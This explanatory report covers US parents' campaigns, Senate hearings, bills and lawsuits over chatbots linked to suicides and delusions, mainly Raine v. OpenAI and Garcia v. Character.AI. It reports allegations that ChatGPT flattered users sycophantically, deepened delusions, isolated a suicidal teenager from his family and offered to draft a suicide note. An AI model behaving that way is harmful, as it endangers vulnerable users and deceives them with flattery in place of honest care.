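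Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, said teenagers might be especially susceptible because the brain becomes highly sensitive to social feedback during puberty, before self-control has caught up. Teenagers also need practice at minor conflicts, which they don't get from a chatbot that agrees with them. Prinstein had good evidence that adolescent friendships predict health and earnings decades later, but much less on what happens when a chatbot takes up some of the time teenagers would spend with friends. He said that researchers "need desperately more research" on the long-term effects.

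Senators of both parties sided with the parents. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, recalled the long fight against tobacco companies and promised a bill that would let people sue AI developers in federal court. Hawley also wanted families to be able to sue. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, compared the chatbots to a car with defective brakes. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, read out her office telephone number twice and dared Zuckerberg to call. Two days later, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

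No senator pressed the parents on what else might have been wrong in their sons' lives, and the companies, which could have done so, chose not to attend. The hearing was therefore a better test of the case's political appeal than of its accuracy. Hours before it began, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers. Its spokesperson Kate Waters told NPR, in a report carried by The Public's Radio, that the company was building a system to estimate users' ages and would give the teenage version to anyone whose age it was unsure of. Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, was unimpressed. In an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI should not target minors until it could prove that ChatGPT was safe for them.

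### Letters, press conferences and a committee vote

The parents continued to campaign after the hearing, mostly by lobbying. Garcia spoke at an October 2025 press conference in support of the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to restrict chatbots for minors (Fox News, *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*). That autumn the Raines wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, urging him to sign AB 1064, a state bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. Maria Raine has also campaigned in California and let a television reporter into Adam's bedroom, which she has left almost untouched (Darrow, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*).

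In April 2026, more than 400 parents signed a letter urging senators to advance the GUARD Act. The Raines, Garcia and Furniss went to Washington for the Judiciary Committee's vote on April 30, which was unanimous. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* reported that lawmakers heard testimony from parents that day. However, Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group allied with the parents, said only that they attended, and committees don't normally take testimony at sessions where they amend and vote on bills. The important testimony had come seven months earlier, at the hearing with the three parents. Blumenthal, a co-author of the bill, named that hearing as part of the work that produced it (Office of Senator Blumenthal).

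There is little sign that families or adult survivors testified at later hearings, in the United States or abroad. Experts gave evidence at a House hearing on chatbots in November 2025, including Wei (2025) on people's emotional use of chatbots. The Human Line Project has briefed lawmakers, which is less public than giving sworn testimony. Families abroad have also turned to American courts. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* includes Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon.

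### Foundations, lawyers and allies

Two of the families work through foundations. The Raines set up the Adam Raine Foundation, which mainly aims to teach teenagers and parents about the risks of AI companionship. It also seeks to limit chatbots' ability to act as a friend or mentor, and offers services to families who have lost a child. But Raine (2025) wrote in *Questions for the Record*, his answers to senators, that a simple public awareness campaign could not solve the problem.

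Garcia chairs the Blessed Mother Mary Foundation, according to Catholic Connect, and met Pope Leo XIV in November 2025. The Diocese of Nashville invited her to speak to Catholic families about AI, and Crisis Magazine's *A Grieving Mother's Call to Action* included her appeal for the Church to resist dehumanizing technology. At the hearing, Furniss testified that a chatbot had turned her son against the family's faith, and Hawley asked several questions about it.

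It is unclear who pays for the parents' travel, but two lawyers probably drafted much of Garcia's and Furniss's written answers. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project and Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center signed both documents, which share long passages word for word, including the line "I am not an expert. I am a parent." The answers can still be sincere, but they don't count as two independent opinions. Raine's answers are worded differently, although Jain's organization also helped prepare his family's lawsuit.

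Lawyers and campaign groups also provide much of the publicity. The Raines give interviews alongside their attorney, Jay Edelson. In *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026*, the Social Media Victims Law Center celebrated Garcia's place on a magazine's list of influential people in AI. In *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media publicized the Raines' letter to Newsom. The group said trade associations for AI and social media companies were spending millions of dollars to oppose the bill the letter supported, along with others. Even with help from lawyers and campaign groups, the parents may be badly outspent.

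Bereaved parents who blamed chatbots could join a movement that other parents had already built against social media. Bergman's firm represents both groups of families, and Common Sense Media promoted AB 1064 together with a bill on warning labels for social media. The 2026 letter accuses Big Tech of deliberately designing "products and platforms" to addict children. Parents could sign it over Instagram as well as ChatGPT, so its 400 signatures are not a count of families harmed by chatbots.

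Other groups have joined for their own reasons. Hawley added statements from the Digital Childhood Alliance and from the founder of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association to the hearing record. In November 2026 the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, joined Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and another organization in suing five AI developers over the danger advanced AI poses to the public (Platkin, Harrow and Whitmer, in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

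### What they want, and where they disagree

All three parents want companies to test chatbots before releasing them, and want families to be able to sue in open court. Furniss also wants an independent body to certify chatbots. Garcia wants companies to recall products already on sale if they can't show the products are safe, and wants Congress to ban forced arbitration in cases like hers. Most states already let minors out of contracts, she noted, so a ban would mainly save families the time it takes to prove this, such as the ten months Furniss spent in arbitration. The parents' lawyers would also benefit from easier lawsuits, but it is hard to see how else a family could get a company's internal records.

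Garcia and Raine also oppose preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. When Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether anyone thought stopping states from regulating AI was a good idea, both said no. Torney had asked Congress to leave the states free to act.

They differ on how much of the technology to keep from children. Garcia told Britt that nobody under 18 should have access to chatbots, at least in their current form, and wants age verification to enforce this. Torney would keep minors away from AI companions and from any chat about mental health or emotional support, but would let them use ChatGPT for homework. Furniss said she was not against AI and compared safeguards to seat belts. Raine questioned whether young people need AI companionship, but asked at minimum that chatbots never discuss suicide or self-harm with a minor. Prinstein proposed even milder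 measures for young people: frequent reminders that the chatbot isn't human, bans on posing as a therapist and on selling children's data, and clear liability.

Accounts of the GUARD Act differ on what it would restrict. Tech Oversight describes a limit on companion chatbots for minors, while Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) describes a ban on chatbots interacting with anyone under 18. A parent could support the limit without supporting the ban.

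Companies' duties in a crisis are harder to settle. Garcia wants a company to alert rescue services when a user is in danger and to tell a parent at once if the accounts are linked. She also wants chatbots to stop bringing up self-harm again in later sessions, and to store nothing about a user's mental health. Meeting all these demands would be difficult, because a company that keeps no record of earlier conversations may not notice a child getting worse. She concedes that cutting off a conversation could make a person in crisis feel worse, but says the product should never have got into that conversation. Torney was more dismissive, calling it "false and cynical" for companies to argue that refusing to discuss mental health might harm teenagers.

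The families disagree with some lawmakers about parental controls more than they disagree with each other. Raine called the controls "the very, very minimum". Garcia wrote that they may be better than nothing but come too late, after the company has made the design choices that do the damage. Both cited a Washington Post columnist who got around ChatGPT's new controls within minutes. In the columnist's test, the warning email took about 24 hours to reach the parent's account.

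This is why the 2026 letter did more than support one bill. Days before the vote, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced the CHATBOT Act, which OpenAI welcomed. It would limit manipulative features, ban targeted advertising to minors, and require companies to offer family accounts through which parents could control a child's use. The parents didn't name the bill, but they warned against "bare minimum safeguards" that Big Tech was willing to support and against placing most of the burden on families. OpenAI's approval doesn't show that the bill is weak, and the bill's limits on manipulative features resemble what Garcia asks for. But Furniss had used every control she could find, so she has good reason to doubt a law that relies on more of them.

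### Children first

No adult survivor testified in September 2025, and most of the demands concern people under 18. Both bills the parents took sides on in 2026 were about minors. Blackburn explained the appeal of focusing on children by listing things the law already keeps from them, including alcohol, tobacco and strip clubs. Lawmakers can add chatbots to that list without having to say what a competent adult may do. Durbin said children's safety was one of the few issues that united his committee.

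An age limit would not have protected Allan Brooks, Micky Small or Brisson's uncle, who were all well over 40, or Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. Raine seemed to see this problem when Britt asked him for the one change that would make a difference. He said that he wouldn't want a 20-year-old spoken to as his son had been, and that the fault was "systemic". His demand that OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o would have covered every user. Testing before release and a right to sue could also protect adults, if lawmakers did not limit them to minors.

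### Grief and general policy

One objection is that grief is a poor guide to policy for everyone else. A bereaved parent has seen the worst outcome but cannot see the teenagers who use a chatbot without harm, or who find comfort in one. Senators who have just heard a father describe his son's death are unlikely to ask how common such deaths are, and none did at this hearing. The parents argue that their cases are not isolated. Garcia says she has spoken with parents across the country whose children had similar experiences. Raine cited Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, though that estimate does not show how many of them would otherwise have lived.

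The parents reply that they never offered to design the policy. When asked which safety measures she would choose, Garcia compared herself to a parent whose child had died in a car sold without an emergency brake, and whom officials then asked how best to build one. She thinks chatbot makers should have to answer such questions before they sell their chatbots. She also wants companies to publish their internal research, which might help show how common the harm is. It seems unfair to dismiss the parents for lacking figures that the companies could collect much more easily.

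This reply supports testing, disclosure and the right to sue well, since none of them requires knowing in advance how dangerous chatbots are. It is a weaker argument for keeping everyone under 18 away from chatbots. Whether that would do more good than harm depends partly on teenagers the parents have never met, including any who would have told a chatbot something they could tell nobody else. Raine argues that such conversations take the place of talking to people who could have stepped in. He believes this happened to Adam, but a teenager with nobody to turn to may be in a different position.

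## The plaintiffs' case in court and the companies' defence

Megan Garcia and the Raines had already filed lawsuits when they asked Congress to make suing easier. Their lawyers argue that a chatbot is a product and that its maker must pay when a flaw in its design injures someone. Adult survivors, who did not testify at the Senate hearing, make the same argument in their suits. Judges have let some claims proceed, but no jury appears to have decided one, so most of what the plaintiffs say about the companies is still allegation.

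### From one Florida suit to 33 cases in San Francisco

Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy.

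In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that point that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the company free to raise the defense again. She accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Google and the founders stayed in the case, which especially pleased Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project). Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the harms and gave the start-up significant help.

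The case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No appeals court had reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind the California judges who now have most of the cases.

The Raines' suit, filed on August 26, 2025, was the first to blame OpenAI for a death. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI and Sam Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". On November 6, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits. Four came from the families of people who had died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The other three came from survivors: Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden, 32, and Jacob Irwin, 30. According to the Tech Justice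 Law Project, the survivors' alleged injuries include involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt. Only two of the eight suits, including the Raines', concern a minor.

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's business partner Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported the estate's allegation that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Less than three weeks later, Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court over his suicide, which it also blamed on ChatGPT.

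OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because the state courts were already dealing with the same events. Seeborg refused in April 2026, so the federal case could continue alongside the state one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that liability for failing to warn depends on which risks a company knew about. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could endanger its users without knowing that it could endanger their relatives, or the reverse. Seeborg did not decide whether either estate had a good claim.

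Most of the state cases now belong to a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. The lawyers behind the seven November suits requested it with OpenAI's support, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order covered 12 cases under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. Until a permanent judge took over, it paused the cases and barred the parties from filing motions over evidence or pursuing challenges to the complaints. The Raines had good reason to object, since their case was the oldest and the delay could set it back the most.

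In coordinated cases, each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury, and trials can be separate. In an earlier dispute over some 600 breast-implant suits, a California appeals court held that one judge could manage the preparation for trial even though the implants, makers and injuries differed.

By December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman. A Canadian mother sued in California in June over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Four more suits followed in October, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the lawyers expected the four suits to join the proceeding too. It is unclear whether Schulman has ruled on the legal strength of the private claims or set a trial date.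 KQED reported on December 1 that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

The parties have also argued over who may see the evidence. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal, saying that it wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. In a different case, a woman who says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her sued in April 2026. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

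Other suits concern mass shootings. Michigan Public reported that families filed seven federal suits in April 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the police. According to Edelson PC (2026), the firm that represents the families, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologized publicly. Later suits allege that public relations officials overruled a safety team that wanted to report the account. OpenAI disputes this allegation (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, 2026). These plaintiffs rely heavily on what OpenAI's staff knew, while the Raines have to rely more on what the software did because nobody has shown that an employee read Adam's messages.

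### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law makes a maker pay for injuries caused by a defective product. A design defect is a flaw in how the product was planned, rather than an error in making one copy of it. Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Strict liability doesn't normally apply to services, so a patient who sues a doctor has to show that the doctor fell below a professional standard. If a chatbot is a product, "a well-developed – some would say 'highly punitive'" body of law applies, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

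In *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), the family's lawyers argue that ChatGPT with GPT-4o is a mass-market product because OpenAI designed it, marketed it, sold it by subscription and supplied the same underlying model to everyone. According to the complaint, Adam had been paying a monthly fee since at least January 2025.

The companies argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product, because customers reach it over the internet, own nothing when they stop paying, and get different replies from one another. They can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which mushroom hunters became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Plaintiffs can point to the same ruling, because the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as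 tools, like a compass. ChatGPT resembles the encyclopedia when it explains a historical event, but unlike a book, it can also remember its user and keep a conversation going.

In Garcia's case, Conway separated the app from the ideas expressed in it. Her distinction suits some of the Raines' complaints. OpenAI switched the memory feature on by default, did not verify Adam's age and had no automatic way of ending a conversation about suicide. Nobody has to judge an idea to criticize those choices. But the Raines' most powerful evidence is what ChatGPT wrote, and memory could have harmed Adam only through the replies it shaped. A judge who applied Conway's distinction strictly could let the product claim proceed and still exclude much of the evidence that makes it persuasive.

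The Raines also sued for negligence, which applies to services as well as products. They would have to show that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care and was careless. Showing a duty could be difficult in California, where the state supreme court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could argue that it owed Adam no more than the pastors owed that young man. The Raines' best reply is that OpenAI, unlike the pastors, designed and sold the chatbot that allegedly made Adam worse.

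### Speech, and text the company's own system wrote

If a court treats chatbot replies as speech, a family may lose its case however terrible the replies were. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court rejected a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to an Ozzy Osbourne album, because the song at issue contained no command to act and the singer had addressed the public at large.

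ChatGPT's replies went only to Adam. The Raines allege that its memory had stored his age, and that it responded to his particular plans by discouraging him from letting his family see evidence of them and offering to draft a note. Such replies are much closer to a private conversation than to a record. But the Raines overstate their case when they say any human being would face prosecution for the same conduct. California makes it a crime to "deliberately" aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and it is hard to say who at OpenAI did so deliberately. Minnesota's supreme court also ruled in 2014, in the case of a man who urged strangers online to kill themselves, that the First Amendment protects encouraging suicide, although a state may punish assisting it.

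Four of the November families use the same California statute to argue negligence per se, meaning that a company that breaks a safety law has failed to take reasonable care. Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). These are civil claims for money, so they can't send anyone to prison.

OpenAI also raised Section 230 as a defense against the Raines, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. This 1996 federal law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger posts a dangerous message on a social network, for example, a person harmed by it can usually sue the stranger but not the network.

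Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's maker, because no third party wrote the chatbot's replies. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and OpenAI's system composed every sentence that Adam received. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have said that it does not protect such text. A company can answer that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompts steer each reply, so the company is not solely responsible for the text. But partial responsibility is enough to make it a provider, and a model that composes new sentences does more than pass on existing text.

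The Raines may also be able to avoid the question by suing over the design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. A federal appeals court let them sue because their complaint concerned Snap's own feature, not anyone's message. That reasoning applies easily to missing age checks and less easily to the chatbot's replies, although the Raines can argue that OpenAI was the author of those replies.

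### Was GPT-4o's design defective?

Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The Raines say GPT-4o is defective under both tests. They argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a homework helper to become a child's closest confidant and then help him plan his death.

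OpenAI could object that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model should work. California courts reserve the consumer expectations test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, so a judge might instead apply the risk-benefit test, which relies on expert testimony. The Raines could still win under that test, because once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, California law makes the company prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI would point to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT to study and work. The Raines would reply that a chatbot can help with chemistry without discussing suicide with a teenager for months.

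The family alleges that OpenAI's written rules required the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. The rules allegedly called for outright refusal of requests for copyrighted text but only "extra care" with suicide. The family also alleges that OpenAI built features to keep users talking. By March 2025 Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and the number of messages eventually passed 650 a day. Such heavy use is consistent with a product designed to be hard to leave, but also with a lonely and depressed teenager finding something that always answered.

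OpenAI's own test results are better evidence. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published new scores for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but it succeeded only 73.5% of the time in tests that ran over several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-4o on single questions, although it expected people to have long conversations. The scores show that the safeguard worked less well in the kind of conversation Adam was having, though they can't prove what OpenAI did before launch.

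Timing weakens the Raines' evidence on sycophancy. Their complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it released on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam died. GPT-4o may well have been sycophantic before then, as the family alleges, but they will need evidence about the earlier version. Survivors whose troubles began in May 2025 or later have a similar problem, because OpenAI had withdrawn the update by then. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI developer had since called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". That phrase would be damaging in front of a jury, but it is weak evidence about any particular reply.

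### Was a safer design feasible?

Like Garcia, the Raines point to copyright safeguards. ChatGPT already refused to reproduce protected books and song lyrics, and the Raines say OpenAI could have used similar technology to end conversations about suicide and direct the user to a person. Adam's messages were often explicit, which made them easier to detect than vague hints. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

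The Raines allege that an image Adam uploaded on his last night scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though OpenAI advertised accuracy of up to 99.8%, and they present this as another failure. OpenAI could use the same score to argue that no detector was reliable enough to end conversations automatically. That would be a good answer to the claim about the final image, but not to the family's whole case, because earlier flags had given the company months to act.

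Safeguards that OpenAI introduced after the Raines sued could also become evidence. American courts usually don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove that a company was careless, because companies might then avoid making them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court declined to apply that rule to strict liability claims. The Raines may therefore be able to cite parental controls and other later changes as evidence that OpenAI could have built them sooner.

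OpenAI argues that Adam broke its rules. In its answer to the complaint, quoted by PC Gamer, the company attributes the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. They also barred users from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The company argued that Adam had bypassed them. It added that its help pages warn people not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it.

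Edelson answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The better legal answer is that misuse helps a maker's defence only when the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI evidently foresaw that users might use ChatGPT for self-harm and get around its safeguards, because it wrote rules against both. Children also often ignore terms of service. The warning about checking output seems irrelevant, since it concerns wrong answers and the Raines are not complaining about factual errors.

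Adams's estate doesn't have this difficulty. Nothing suggests she agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the company can't easily say she broke them. It could still argue that her son misused the product.

### Did the design cause the death?

In California, a company is liable for a design defect only if the defect was a substantial factor in causing the injury. The defect need not be the only cause, but a jury would ordinarily have to find that Adam would probably not have died when he did without it. The Raines say that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, validated his despair and gave him practical help with suicide. They say his use of ChatGPT changed in autumn 2024, when he began to confide in it after using it for schoolwork.

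OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and argues that a full reading of his chats shows this, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also accused the family of quoting the chats selectively.

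The 100 referrals are a weaker defence than they seem. The Raines acknowledge in their complaint that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, but allege that it then continued the harmful conversation. A referral followed by practical help with self-harm could have left Adam worse off than no reply at all. To judge that, a jury would need to read the exchanges in sequence. The family chose to unseal much of the record, which suggests they aren't worried that the context would weaken their case.

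Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious problem for his parents, though they may not defeat the case. American courts generally don't let a company escape liability merely because a healthier user would have been safe. But the Raines still have to show that GPT-4o caused their son's death. Adam had lived with such thoughts for years, and he may have been coping until he started using the chatbot, or he may have been getting worse anyway. Experts will have to help the jury decide, and research on whether chatbots cause such harm will matter to all the cases.

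OpenAI can also argue that Adam's death was his own act. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the link between an earlier wrong and the death. Many now make exceptions, for example when the defendant's conduct produced the mental state that led to the suicide. The Raines would argue that this exception applies because ChatGPT had influenced Adam's state of mind for months. They would first have to prove that influence.

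California lets juries divide the blame, even in strict liability cases. If jurors set the damages at $10 million and found Adam 30% at fault, his parents would receive $7 million. OpenAI's arguments about misuse may therefore be more likely to reduce an award than to prevent one.

Other cases avoid some of the Raines' difficulties. In *Brooks v. OpenAI, Amended Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that he used ChatGPT uneventfully for nearly two years, until the product changed without warning, and that he had no earlier mental illness. He is alive to testify, and his chats with a second chatbot may help to show when and why he stopped believing ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old who died in Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems, and that the police found no family or emotional cause. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and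 "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count fits the father's account of an unhealthy philosophical fixation, but it does not show whether Mathias or the chatbot was leading the conversation.

At the other extreme, a man with diagnosed bipolar disorder sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). He needs to claim only that the chatbot made an existing illness worse. That may be easier to believe, but the damages are harder to calculate, since some of his suffering would have happened anyway.

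The causal chain is longer when the user attacks somebody else. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases if the families could prove that OpenAI's staff had discussed reporting the attacker's account.

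### The law firms and their fees

The Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021, brought product claims against social networks before it turned to chatbots. Tech Justice Law combines lawsuits with policy advocacy and usually works with a larger firm. The two organizations filed Garcia's suit together, and by November 2025 they had six cases pending against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI. Edelson PC, a trial firm, represents the Raines, Adams's estate, the Tumbler Ridge families and the woman who says she was stalked. Tech Justice Law is no longer involved in the Raines' case.

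These lawyers share a legal theory but compete for control of the litigation. In a coordinated proceeding, the judge can appoint lead counsel, who decide which witnesses to question and which arguments to put first. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) noted that the court would have to choose lead counsel. Edelson's clients had opposed coordination, and the firm, which has the oldest and best-known case, has a lot to lose if another firm leads.

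Lawyers in injury cases usually work for a contingency fee, which is a share of what the client recovers, often between a third and 40%. A client who recovers nothing pays no fee. A family that settled for $3 million at 40% would pay its lawyers $1.2 million, and the firm would normally also be repaid for the expenses it had advanced. The fee agreements in the chatbot cases are private, and Tech Justice Law may work on different terms.

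An ordinary family probably could not afford to sue OpenAI without a contingency fee. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be coordinated estimated that preparing the first eight would mean questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath, and searching terabytes of records. A contingency fee moves that cost and risk to the law firm. It also gives the firm reason to choose people with severe injuries and detailed chat logs, and to turn away those who would be expensive to represent and likely to lose. The cases in court are therefore a poor guide to how common or serious such harms usually are.

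The fee can also give lawyers and clients different interests late in a case. A firm that has spent millions of dollars may prefer a guaranteed payment now to a trial it could lose, while a parent may care more about making the company's documents public. The client decides whether to settle, but usually relies on the lawyer's advice about the chances of winning.

### What a settlement gives and withholds

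A settlement gives a family money without the risk of losing at trial or years of appeals, and it spares them the trial itself. Mandi Furniss's son had to answer the company's questions under oath against his treatment team's advice, and in a suicide case the defence will look for other explanations in the family's home life. OpenAI has said that its response to the Raines includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Parents can reasonably settle to avoid hearing those facts argued in public.

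The public gets much less from a settlement, because the company normally admits nothing and the evidence it has handed over usually stays confidential. By settling, Character.AI and Google avoided a jury verdict on whether the app had harmed Sewell and an appeals court ruling on whether its output was speech. Garcia had told senators that Character.AI was withholding her son's last messages as trade secrets. The settlement terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether she has since seen those messages.

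A family can bargain for more than money. The Raines want the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically, verify ages and delete any models it built from minors' conversations without proper safeguards. OpenAI could agree to some of this in a settlement, and a judge could enforce it if the agreement said so. But a company will probably pay more for a confidential settlement, so a family that insists on open records may have to accept less money.

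The coordinated proceeding makes it harder for OpenAI to buy that silence one family at a time. Settling with the Raines would leave dozens of other plaintiffs, and lawyers can often use documents from one coordinated case in the rest. Judges who manage many similar claims often try a few first so that both sides can see how juries react and estimate what the remaining cases are worth. If Schulman does this, the families in those first trials will take most of the risk, and the others will be able to negotiate after seeing the verdicts.

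## The case against broad restrictions: companies, civil-liberties groups and users of GPT-4o

If the Raines win their case, OpenAI will have to pay them, and other users will lose nothing directly. A ban on companion chatbots for minors, or the withdrawal of a model, would also affect people chatbots haven't harmed. AI companies, civil-liberties groups and some of ChatGPT's most devoted users have argued against such broad restrictions. These groups are hardly allies, since the devoted users want regulators to investigate OpenAI.

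### Treating adults like adults

On the day the three parents testified in the Senate, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that these three principles conflict and that OpenAI would balance them differently depending on a user's age. He wrote that adults should be able to use ChatGPT as they like "within very broad bounds of safety". For example, it would not flirt by default, but it should if an adult asked. It should also help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide, although it would not normally give instructions for suicide. The company's internal slogan for this was "Treat our adult users like adults".

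For teenagers, safety would come before privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would refuse to flirt with them or discuss suicide, even in fiction. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

The case for adult freedom starts from OpenAI's estimate that well under 1% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A rule that applies to everyone restricts hundreds of millions of people to protect that small group, when a company might protect the group better by recognizing distress and responding to it. Society also mostly lets adults decide for themselves whether to take other risks, such as drinking or joining a religious movement their relatives dislike. A chatbot that refused every dark subject would restrict people who don't need protection, such as a crime novelist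 doing research.

Some opponents of broad rules extend the argument to children. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that many lawmakers were copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy, where these measures had been ineffective. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, and Ambrose warned that the resulting mix of state laws could burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose preferred parental controls, transparency, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

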